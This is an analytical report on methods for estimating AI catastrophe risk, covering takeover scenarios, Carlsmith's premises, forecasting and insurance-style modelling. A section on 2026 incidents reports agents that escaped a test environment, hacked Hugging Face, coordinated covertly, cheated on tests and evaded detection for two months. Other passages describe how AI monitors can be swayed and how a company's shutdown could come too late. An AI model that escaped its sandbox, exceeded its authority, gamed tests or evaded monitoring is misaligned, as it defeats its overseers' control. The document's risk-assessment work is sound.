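Chin's historical comparisons also differ widely. Chin compares sudden loss of control to the Chilean coup of 1973, which led to 17 years of military dictatorship. The comparison for gradual loss of control is the Flash Crash of May 2010, in which automated trading helped erase almost $1 trillion from the American stock market before prices rebounded, all in less than half an hour. The coup is the better comparison for a permanent loss of influence because it was hard to reverse, while the market soon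 recovered.

### What researchers expected in 2021

In a 2021 survey, researchers in AI safety and governance were asked to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term prospects. They divided the probability among a sudden takeover, Christiano's two stories, war, deliberate misuse and "other". Of the 135 researchers invited, 75 replied. The median for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%.

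Few of the researchers found the five scenarios about equally likely, and the medians are similar because strong opinions cancelled out. About 77% gave at least one scenario a probability of 5% or less, and every scenario was given 70% or more by at least one respondent. The respondents also reported low confidence, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The question itself was ambiguous, because its definition included catastrophes that people could have prevented by making better use of AI.

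The survey predates ChatGPT and is now mainly of historical interest, but its high figure for "other" is still a good reason not to model only the best-known scenarios.

### A fault tree without numbers

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for the sudden version. In their model, a catastrophe requires all six of these conditions:

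- AI can reach superintelligence by repeatedly improving itself.
- People build a system able to start that process.
- Containment fails.
- People fail to give the system safe goals.
- The system doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities to the conditions in their tree, because many of the parameters were too uncertain to quantify without much more research. An analyst can still use the tree to match each proposed safeguard to the condition it would block, since preventing any one condition is enough to prevent the catastrophe. If four of a company's five safeguards concern containment, the company is relying heavily on preventing one condition.

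The tree also contains an assumption that no choice of probabilities could correct. Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that humanity's loss of control over its future is catastrophic only if the AI system goes on to cause a disaster. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, permanently losing that control is itself the disaster. The same future could therefore count as safe in one model and as the worst outcome in the other.

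### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith assigned a probability to each premise of a similar argument about power-seeking AI systems. Each estimate assumes the earlier premises are true, and all of them cover the period up to 2070.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power would help them | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% |
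| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

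The result is about 5%, and Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for routes that don't fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which premise he changed his mind about.

A reader in December 2026 might consider the first two premises settled, because companies already sell AI agents that plan their own work and outperform the best people at some kinds of research. Setting both to 1 and keeping Carlsmith's other estimates gives 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.099, or about 10%. But those estimates should probably change too. The 40% for the third premise took into account that researchers might have 50 years to make progress on safety, so a reader who thinks such systems are already here should probably raise that estimate.

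Carlsmith asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". He also has doubts about the whole exercise, partly because the argument describes a very specific future and such visions are usually wrong, and partly because the people he talks to most about the subject already worry about it.

### The dispute over multiple stages

Long arguments can produce probabilities that are too low, an error that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, named the "multiple stage fallacy". In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied this objection to Carlsmith's 5% estimate. Soares argued that people who want to seem reasonable give each uncertain premise a probability near 50%. Six such premises give 1 in 64, or about 1.5%, and three give 1 in 8, or 12.5%. Carlsmith's estimate lies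 between these figures, so Soares suspected that it came mostly from the multi-stage format.

Soares thinks the estimates for later steps should be much closer to 100%, because if the first few surprising steps have happened, some common cause is probably behind the whole series. As an example of setting these estimates too low, he cites a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into stages and concluded that Trump was very unlikely to win it. But a candidate strong enough to survive the early stages was also more likely to survive the later ones.

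Soares's own estimates for a three-premise version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. Using all six premises, he got about 69%. He took the drop as a sign that he too had not fully corrected for the problem.

Soares also showed that the same method can make survival look unlikely. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), the technical problem is fairly easy (75%), and researchers approach it seriously and competently (60%). The chance of survival is then 22.5%. He did not endorse these figures, but they look as moderate as Carlsmith's.

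Carlsmith had anticipated part of the objection. He warns in his report that extra premises can push an estimate down, and he repeats the argument with fewer premises in an appendix. In his replies to Soares, he says that some predictions really do require many things to go a certain way, such as the prediction that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Stating that prediction in fewer premises would only hide how unlikely it is. If one cause drives several premises, he would make that cause a separate premise. He also points out that humanity might survive without meeting all three of Soares's conditions.

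The right number of stages depends on the claim, but people also find it hard to imagine that the earlier stages have really happened. A reviewer can test for this problem by asking an author for one chain of conditions that leads to catastrophe and another that leads to survival. Someone who accepted both Carlsmith's 5% for catastrophe and the 22.5% for survival would have accounted for only 27.5% of possible futures, and would have to decide which estimate was too low.

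### Bands instead of percentages

Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) avoid precise probabilities. In their method, as Murray and colleagues describe it, assessors place each scenario in a broad band for likelihood and another for severity, then combine the two in a risk matrix with ten levels. The bands span orders of magnitude. For likelihood, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest this formula:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if misused)

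Probability ranges make it harder to mistake a guess for a measurement, but the uncertainty still grows when the factors are multiplied. If each of the three factors is between 1% and 10%, the result is between one in a million and one in a thousand. The middle factor also suits misuse better than loss of control. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, for example, people lose influence while using AI as intended.

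The method's search for hazards may be more useful here than its formula. According to Jackson and colleagues, assessors work systematically through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the areas of life it could affect. They trace paths forward from the system and backward from the harm. This could turn up some of the scenarios that the 2021 survey left under "other", though Murray and colleagues warn that there could be an overwhelming number.

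### Scoring the warning signs

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures conditions that could lead to loss of control instead of estimating its probability. The researchers used 29 tasks to score 13 AI models on misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and the ability to evade monitoring. They multiplied the three scores to get an overall loss-of-control score, which is high only when all three conditions are present to some degree.

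Huang and colleagues then ran the models through 400 contained simulations. A case counted as a failure only if the model completed a harmful objective and a second AI model, acting as the monitor, did not detect it. The overall scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the models' average failure rates, where 1 would be a perfect match. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, so a capability test alone would not have shown that Gemini was more prone to failure. Huang and colleagues link this difference to monitoring evasion.

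The result is encouraging, because the score comes from tests that take fewer resources than long simulations. But with only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95. Across individual scenarios, the correlation was 0.57, which leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained. Huang and colleagues built the simulations from the same kinds of behaviour that they used for the score, so the score may be much worse at predicting failures they didn't think of.

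### What the incidents of 2026 change

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restated Carlsmith's premises as narrower claims, such as the claim that AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Several incidents in 2026 provided evidence on such claims.

The largest incident began during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. In July, agents escaped from their closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, according to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*.

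Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους*, a Greek news report on the investigation, says that 688 agents joined the attack. Many wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their test, but almost all of them took part anyway. One agent began giving others instructions, although nobody had programmed it to. OpenAI had accidentally given an impossible task to the agents that communicated with each other, which led them to look for ways around the rules.

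In this run, 688 of the 1,200 agents (57%) joined the attack. The agents came from only two AI models and read each other's messages, so the result is closer to one observation than to 1,200 and is weak evidence of how often an agent would join an attack like this. In another run, perhaps none of them would have attacked, or nearly all. If the agents had decided independently, the 57% estimate would be accurate to within about three percentage points.

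The incident also provides evidence on how quickly a company notices rogue agents. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the agents hacked through several systems over two months before anyone realised what they were doing. A model that assumes detection within hours should at least be stress-tested with a two-month delay. The evidence for those two months is thinner than for the attack itself, because OpenAI limited METR's investigation to one week. OpenAI's own report covers the whole period, but in less depth.

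METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told the newspaper that the AI models METR used to analyse the incident were often swayed by the agents' reasoning. Those models were similar to the ones involved in the attack. This matters for any safeguard that uses one AI system to watch another. Two monitors that each miss 10% of attacks together miss 1% if they fail independently, but nearly 10% if the same arguments fool both.

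By May 2026, METR had documented 44 incidents at major AI developers in which agents escaped from test environments, faked results or otherwise acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. An analyst can't turn this number into a rate without knowing how many tasks the agents performed. METR wants investigators to find out whether such behaviour comes from particular training methods and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. The answers would help analysts decide which stages to include in a model and what values to give them.

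### Which stories the incidents support

The Hugging Face attack best fits Christiano's story about missed targets. The agents were trying to get the answers to a test, and Newsbeast reports that OpenAI's agents also cheated on tests unrelated to cybersecurity, including one that involved a spreadsheet. The attack also supports one part of the takeover story, because the agents gained access they weren't supposed to have as a means to another goal. But it counts against the idea that the danger must come from a single brilliant system. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that the agents worked together on goals they could not have achieved individually.

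The incident provides little evidence for or against the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*, which concerns the economy and the state. METR's use of AI to analyse the agents' behaviour is a small example of the dependence on AI that the paper describes, but one investigation can't show whether society as a whole is losing influence.

The incidents also cover only the early steps, showing that agents will exceed their authority, cooperate and try to hide what they are doing. They don't show whether agents could keep running while a company and a government tried to shut them down, or cause damage on the scale of Carlsmith's fourth premise. The Hugging Face attack therefore doesn't come close to justifying a higher probability for every later step.

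The events of 2026 provide some evidence on how people respond to a warning. Carlsmith gave his fourth premise a 35% chance of being false partly because he expected smaller failures to prompt action first. Soares expected society to waste such warnings. After the attack, OpenAI published a plan to strengthen its security, and members of Congress promoted bills on independent oversight and emergency shutdown. But companies still did not have to report such incidents, according to The Indian Express. Both the incident and the response were modest. Carlsmith had argued that people would respond far more strongly to an AI system that killed 50 million people, so these events can't settle his disagreement with Soares.

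### What can be stress-tested now

Carlucci and colleagues examined a generic AI company that uses coding agents internally. They worked from public documents, using methods from other safety-critical industries to examine who controls each process and what information those controllers receive. In their first analysis, they found about 50 points where the published arrangements were incomplete or inconsistent. For instance, the documents name someone who can expand the use of a model before an audit, but nobody who can restrict or pause it. A real company may have such a person, but outsiders can't check.

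They also question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough, given how fast agents act. A company can test this today by calculating how many actions its agents could take before the first alert. For example, 1,000 agents that each act once every 10 seconds would take 180,000 actions in that time.

A reverse stress test would start from the point where the company can no longer stop its agents. Suppose engineers think the agents would need four hours to set up working copies outside the company. An alert takes 30 minutes, a human review takes an hour, and a decision to shut the agents down takes two hours, so the company has half an hour to spare. On a Sunday night, the decision might take six hours because it takes longer to find someone with the authority to make it, and the company would be three and a half hours too late.

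The company can measure its own delays with unannounced drills. The estimate that the system needs four hours is much less certain. A more capable system might need only one, and the company would then be too late even on a weekday. Some of the drills should use a team that knows how the monitoring works and tries to avoid it, because otherwise they would test the safeguards only against agents that don't react to them.

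Parts of the slower stories can also be tested. A government department could work without AI for a day each year and record which services fail and how long they take to recover. A police force could compare reported crime with surveys of victims to see whether its targets still reflect what people care about. A trend over several years would show whether people were becoming less able to take back control, though neither test gives the probability of a catastrophe.

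Analysts can't yet usefully stress-test the later steps, such as whether a system far more capable than today's would seek power and whether it could keep that power. Nobody knows what a severe but plausible value would be for either. For those steps, it is better to write several storylines with different structures and attach numbers only to the parts that a company or a government can measure.

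## Using the two methods together and checking the result

One way to combine the two methods is to attach numbers to the measurable parts of a storyline. Touzet and colleagues find that most work on AI risk still treats scenario building and risk estimation separately. When the two are separate, analysts tend to estimate whatever they have data on, even if it isn't an important step toward harm.

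### Story first, then numbers

Environmental researchers have combined stories with models for more than twenty years. Joseph Alcamo set out the usual procedure, story-and-simulation, in the European Environment Agency's *Scenarios as tools for international environmental assessments* (2001). A group writes several storylines that cover a range of futures. Modellers convert the driving forces in each storyline into input values and run their model. The group then revises the storylines based on the results, the modellers adjust the inputs, and the cycle repeats.

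Combining a narrative with a model forces writers to be definite. If a storyline says that crime "surges", the modeller has to know whether there are more criminals or whether each one commits more crimes. The benefit has limits, though. Kosow (2015) reports in *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios* that Alcamo himself saw storyline writers' unstated assumptions as a main weakness of the approach.

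Much can go wrong when modellers turn a storyline into input values. According to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), a storyline can have several equally plausible interpretations. Even the word "region" might mean a part of the world, a country or a district. Suppose a storyline says that AI makes extortion "much easier". One modeller doubles both the number of groups and the number of attempts each makes, which raises the yearly harm from $16 million to $64 million. Another raises the success rate of every step to its stressed value and gets $144 million. Both interpretations fit the storyline, so its writer should see the input values before anyone runs the model.

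Modellers are also supposed to catch inconsistencies in the story, but Kosow notes that they can do so only where the story and the model overlap. For example, they could use the extortion model to find the error in a story where three groups cause $1 billion of harm with 10 attempts each, because even if all 30 attempts succeeded, at $2 million each the harm would be only $60 million. They could not use it to check whether the police would need a month to identify the groups.

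A more formal check is to score how strongly each development supports or hinders the others. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) does this for Germany's energy transition, using 15 factors with three possible states each, which gives about 14 million combinations. A combination counts as consistent if every factor is in the state that the other factors support most. A language model played all the experts who chose the factors, scored the links and turned the selected pathway into model inputs. Critics can trace each number to an argument in the transcripts, which total more than 250,000 words. But the five simulated experts on a panel share one model's blind spots, and Ross and Ross warn that a consistent combination may still not make a coherent story.

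SEI, an environmental research institute, objects that story-and-simulation seems to be meant for exercises that already have a model. Most AI catastrophes don't have one, so scenario builders first need the story to work out what a model should contain.

### An event the extortion model lacked

A writer who follows one extortion gang and keeps asking what it would do next may well think of the attack through a software supplier that the original model left out. Suppose this time the supplier sells payroll software to 25,000 customers instead of 1,000, and the gang locks every customer's computers. At $2 million per customer, the damage is $50 billion. If this has a 1% chance of happening in any year, it adds 0.01 × $50 billion = $500 million to the expected yearly harm of $16 million. Doubling any single parameter of the original model added only $16 million.

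Both new numbers are invented, so the analyst should try others:

| Yearly chance | Damage of $5 billion | Damage of $50 billion | Damage of $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $5 million | $50 million | $200 million |
| 1% | $50 million | $500 million | $2 billion |
| 5% | $250 million | $2.5 billion | $10 billion |

The results differ by a factor of 2,000, so $516 million is too uncertain to quote as a forecast. The table is still enough to make some decisions. Suppose the government can afford either to halve ordinary extortion, which saves $8 million a year, or to halve the chance of a supplier failure, which saves $250 million a year. Protecting suppliers is the better choice unless the annual chance of a failure multiplied by the damage is less than $16 million. If a failure would cause $50 billion in damage, halving extortion is better only if failures happen less than once in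 3,125 years.

The average also doesn't describe any real year. In 99 years out of 100 the harm is about $16 million, and in the other it is about $50 billion. The government's $1 billion compensation fund would easily cover the losses in an ordinary year but only 2% of the losses after a supplier failure. An official who saw only the average of $516 million might think the fund was large enough.

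The story also makes the damage figure easier to question. If the supplier can restore every customer from one backup, $2 million per company is far too high, but if 25,000 companies need help from the same few security firms, it may be too low. An engineer who knows the supplier could say which is more likely.

### Numbers first, then a story

Analysts can instead use scenario discovery to find the conditions in which a policy fails, then write a story for each group of failures. For the compensation fund, those conditions were stressed values for the number of groups, the attempts per group and the third step. The stories help because a minister can't tell from three numbers what would lead to such a failure or what warning there would be.

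A writer therefore looks for something that would raise all three. Perhaps somebody rents out an AI tool that locks victims' files without human supervision. The tool is cheap, so 40 new groups take up extortion. It needs little attention, so each group attacks more often, and it works faster than defenders can respond. In this story, the rental price is a possible warning sign, and going after the seller instead of 60 groups is a possible countermeasure that the model didn't include. The story also links the parameters, because a tool that can lock files on its own can probably break into networks too. The planner should therefore prepare for the case in which all five parameters are stressed and the harm is $2.16 billion.

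If several writers can't think of a cause for a group of failures, the planner can give that group lower priority, though the writers may just lack imagination. Someone still has to write stories without looking at the model first, to find events the model leaves out, such as the supplier failure.

### Turning branch points into forecasting questions

A storyline's branch points can also become questions with dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* describes one method, in which experts build simplified Bayesian networks of forecasting questions. They look for events in the next few years that would greatly change their view of a distant outcome, then for later events that would matter if the earlier ones happened.

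The institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three highly skilled generalist forecasters, and came away with 75 questions. One was whether revenue from deep learning would double every two years from 2023 to 2030. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, given different answers to the questions. On average, the questions due to be settled in 2030 were nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

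A question is informative if its answer would change the forecast. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5%. One question has a 20% chance of a "yes", which would raise the forecast to 13%, and a "no" would lower it to 3%. The expected change is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2 percentage points. If another question is equally likely to move the forecast to 5.5% or 4.5%, the expected change is only half a percentage point, and the question is hardly worth following.

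The evidence for the method is thin, because it comes from eight people judging what would change their own minds. Nobody will know for decades whether those changes would have been right. Outside forecasters can work on the shorter-term questions, however, since Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) put ten questions from the project online. A shared tree may also suit only some of the people who use it. The essay *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* points out that people who disagree often divide up the problem in different ways. It suggests that one person fill in another's tree with their own probabilities. This shows the two people where any remaining disagreement lies.

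Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to ask how a decision would change the outcome, because an official can't tell from a 20% chance of an event whether a particular action would reduce it. For the supplier failure, the government could ask for two forecasts of the chance of an attack that hits more than 10,000 customers by the end of 2028, one with a rule that suppliers must test updates on a few customers first and one without it. The difference between the forecasts is an estimate of the rule's effect.

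### Writers and underwriters

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) is the most fully worked-out proposal for combining the two methods. One group would write detailed stories of AI catastrophes, and another, with experience in insurance underwriting, would estimate how often each catastrophe would happen and what it would cost.

Carpenter and colleagues model their proposal on an exercise in the US government's terrorism insurance programme. In the 2024 round, insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, lost business and workers' compensation if a bomb spread radioactive material from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The scenario specified the wind direction and the neighbourhoods affected. No such attack has ever happened, but insurers could compare the affected area with the buildings and workers they cover. They did not have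 to estimate how likely the attack was, so the exercise is a precedent for only half of the proposal.

Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into three classes: unimagined, imagined but not yet observed, and observed. An event moves from the first class to the second when someone tells a story about it, and it may later move to the third if it happens. For their model, the researchers assume that people record every story and never forget it, so no event moves back to an earlier class.

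They describe the losses with a compound Poisson process, which is common in insurance:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. Catastrophes arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year, and the time since the last one doesn't affect the chance of another. If the average loss is ξ, the expected yearly loss is λ × ξ. For the supplier failure, λ is 0.01 and ξ is $50 billion, which again gives $500 million. If σ is the standard deviation of the loss per event, the standard deviation of the yearly loss is √(λ(σ² + ξ²)). Even if every supplier failure cost exactly $50 billion, the standard deviation of the yearly loss would be $5 billion, ten times the expected loss.

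An analyst who relies only on history estimates λ by dividing the number of past events by the number of years. If no supplier has failed in this way in 20 years, the estimate is 0 ÷ 20 = 0, and the supplier adds nothing to the expected harm. The alternative, which Carpenter and colleagues call the process-knowable risk estimate, adds the imagined events to the observed ones:

estimated yearly loss = (λ × ξ for observed events) + (λ × ξ for imagined events)

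For extortion this comes to $16 million + $500 million = $516 million. They also consider an analyst who doesn't write stories but still notices a share π of the imagined risk, perhaps from reading the news. This analyst's estimate is too low by (1 − π) × λ × ξ, which is $400 million if π is 0.2. The shortfall shrinks if such analysts get better at noticing risks, so organised speculation adds most in its early rounds.

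After each round, the organisers publish the story and the estimates, then commission another story if it seems likely to be worth its cost. Stories are more useful if they include a step where somebody could have prevented the loss. In the supplier story, this might be when the locked files start to spread, if the supplier could cut off its customers at once.

### Why the two groups should work separately

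People who imagine an event in detail tend to think it more likely, so the writer of a story is likely to overestimate its probability. Separate estimators can read an alarming story and still judge it almost impossible. Carpenter and colleagues consider this essential because an exaggerated estimate could lead a regulator to ban or delay a useful technology. They also assume that each round of writing is independent, but note that a team that works repeatedly on one kind of risk may lose the benefit of different approaches.

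Separating the writers from the estimators solves only part of the problem, because the estimators still read the same vivid story. In their analysis of frightened writers and calm estimators, Carpenter and colleagues assume that the estimators' errors get smaller as the catastrophe gets larger. The opposite seems more likely, since underwriters mostly have experience with small, frequent losses. To check how the story affects the estimates, the organisers can give half of the estimators the full story and the other half a single sentence, such as "an attack through one software supplier locks the computers of 25,000 companies". If the first half gives the higher probability, the organisers have to find out whether the story gave them relevant information or swayed them only because it was vivid.

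Complete separation would also stop estimators from questioning the writers about the storyline. In the health ministry's storyline, an engineer exposed the biggest gap by asking why the supplier didn't revoke the agents' access. Estimators need to be able to ask such questions, which they could do in writing. The writers could then send the answers to everyone without suggesting any numbers.

### Testing the comparison with history

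Carpenter and colleagues assume in a footnote that an analyst who doesn't speculate can't estimate the imagined risk better than one who does. The claim that history alone underestimates risk depends on this assumption. The formula for the shortfall therefore compares the two analysts' estimates with each other, not with the true risk.

Suppose the estimators put the chance of a supplier failure at 1% a year, but it is really 0.01%. The true expected harm is $16 million + $5 million = $21 million. The analyst who used only history underestimates it by $5 million, and the one who speculated overestimates it by $495 million. Leaving out an event makes the total too low by that event's true expected harm. Including it reduces the error only if the estimate of its expected harm is less than twice the true value. Carpenter and colleagues write that even biased speculation is better than none as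 long as it produces new scenarios. Such speculation does improve the list of events, but it can make the estimate of total harm less accurate.

They allow for errors in the estimated losses but assume that these errors average zero. Estimates based on detailed stories may well be too high on average, and adding more stories would then increase the total error instead of cancelling it out.

The total also depends on how the organisers group the stories. The model averages the estimates from stories about the same risk but adds the estimates for different risks. Suppose a gang enters the payroll supplier with a stolen password in one story and through a software flaw in another, and the estimators put each at $500 million a year. The total is $500 million if the organisers treat the stories as two accounts of one risk, or $1 billion if they treat them as separate risks. The organisers should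 decide on the grouping before they see any estimates.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge several other problems. Real attacks often come in clusters because criminals copy methods that work, but a Poisson process assumes that one attack doesn't make the next more likely. An AI system that wanted to cause harm might read the published stories and do something they don't describe, which is a reason to keep some of them private. A long list of stories may also make the group that wrote it overconfident, because it will still leave out events that nobody imagined.

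Nobody has tested the process on real data, and Carpenter and colleagues say the best way to find out whether it is useful is to try it. A trial could mix stories about rare catastrophes with stories about smaller events whose outcomes will be known within a year, such as whether an attack reaches 100 customers through one supplier. The organisers could then give less weight to the estimates of anyone who regularly misjudged the smaller events. People who judge those well may still misjudge a $50 billion event, but poor results would be a clear warning.

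### Planning for what a government must be able to do

Some planners don't need to know a scenario's probability. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue against predicting the most likely crisis and preparing for that. Britain's risk register ranked pandemic influenza first from 2008 to 2020, but the country's preparations did not allow for spread by people without symptoms, which happened with COVID-19. Britain's national security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have an annual probability below 1 in 100,000, which could exclude many AI catastrophes.

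Their alternative starts from a varied set of scenarios covering four kinds of crisis, which are loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each kind they picked three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and looked for scenarios covering all eight combinations. They then asked what capabilities a government would need in each scenario. For each capability, they assessed whether it would help, whether officials could improvise it in time, whether anything could replace it, and what side effects it would have.

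The team had time to rate only 13 of its 65 capabilities, and no more than two people rated each one. Officials could have improvised only one of the 13, and some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 at once. Getting institutions to act together and working with other countries ranked near the top under most of the priority-setting rules the team tried. With so few raters, these results mainly show that the method can be carried out.

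The approach works well for the supplier failure. A legal power to make a software company cut off its customers within an hour could help against an extortion gang, a hostile state or the health ministry's runaway agents. A government could create that power without agreeing on which of the three is most likely.

But counting scenarios still introduces weights indirectly. Twelve of the 15 scenarios that the US government used for its list of capabilities involved terrorism, so a capability useful only against terrorists could score 80%. Mengesha and colleagues admit that the contents of the set act as hidden weights, and that their coarse ratings can't show how to divide a budget. This kind of evidence may be enough to justify a legal power that costs little, but a $5 billion stockpile would need at least a rough estimate of how often the country would use it.

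### Choosing by purpose

In their 2026 report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues similarly advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of optimising for one predicted date. If credible forecasts for an AI capability run from 2027 to 2040, a planner could write one scenario for each end of the range and look for measures that help in both. For measures that make sense only at one end, the planner should record what evidence would justify them. Sarma and colleagues also suggest choosing the kind of evidence to suit each policy. Security measures should respond to what AI systems have demonstrated, whereas help for workers can respond to observed job losses, provided the government has set up the programmes beforehand.

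A planner could choose a method in four steps:

1. Write down the decision, who will make it and when.
2. Take scenarios from the whole range of credible forecasts, including the inconvenient end.
3. Pick a starting method from the table below.
4. Use the other method on the weakest part of the result, and stop when more work could no longer change the decision.

| Decision | Start with | Then |
|---|---|---|
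| What officials must be able to do in a crisis | A varied set of storylines | List the capabilities that help in most of them |
| Which safeguard to pay for | A parameter model | Write a story for the cases in which the chosen safeguard fails |
| How large a fund to hold, or whether a risk is below a limit | A storyline for each route to the harm | Have separate estimators judge the chance and the loss |
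| What evidence should change the plan | A storyline's branch points | Turn them into dated, conditional questions |

The fourth step matters because analysts could continue with either method indefinitely. If the government would protect software suppliers whether the yearly chance of failure was 0.1% or 5%, it has no reason to pay for a better estimate unless it also has to set an insurance premium.

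### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer who has only an afternoon can ask for four things. The supplier failure shows what each might look like.

- **A written list of assumptions.** It should include the structural ones. For the supplier failure these are 25,000 customers, $2 million each, a 1% yearly chance, no quick recovery from backups, and no connection between the supplier failure and the number of ordinary attacks. Sarma and colleagues recommend documenting assumptions in the same way across different models, so that a reader can see why their results differ.

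- **The result that would change the conclusion.** Here it is a chance and a damage that multiply to less than $16 million a year, because the government should then spend its money on ordinary extortion. If the authors can't name any such result, their conclusion doesn't depend on the analysis.

- **At least one rival structure.** Instead of giving the supplier failure its own yearly chance, suppose that one in 10,000 successful break-ins happens to be at a major supplier. In a normal year there are 100 break-ins, so the expected number of supplier failures is still 0.01 and the expected harm is still $516 million. In the severe year, with 60 groups and 50 attempts each, there are 2,700 break-ins and the expected number of supplier failures rises to 0.27. The expected harm is then about $15.7 billion, compared with $2.7 billion if the yearly chance stays at 1%. Nobody could have seen this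 difference by checking the two structures against a normal year.

- **A date for revision.** The authors should also name events that would bring it forward, and the person who has to act on them. Sarma and colleagues suggest, for instance, reconsidering plans that assume slow progress if AI systems come to automate more than half of AI research. But they warn against tripwires that set off a fixed response, because AI has already passed many remarkable milestones without any large change in policy. A milestone can still trigger a meeting. For the supplier failure, the review could take place in three months, or within a week of the next attack that spreads through a supplier. Without a date, a scenario can stay in use long after the threat has changed. According to Mengesha and colleagues, this happened to the American planning scenarios from the mid-2000s.
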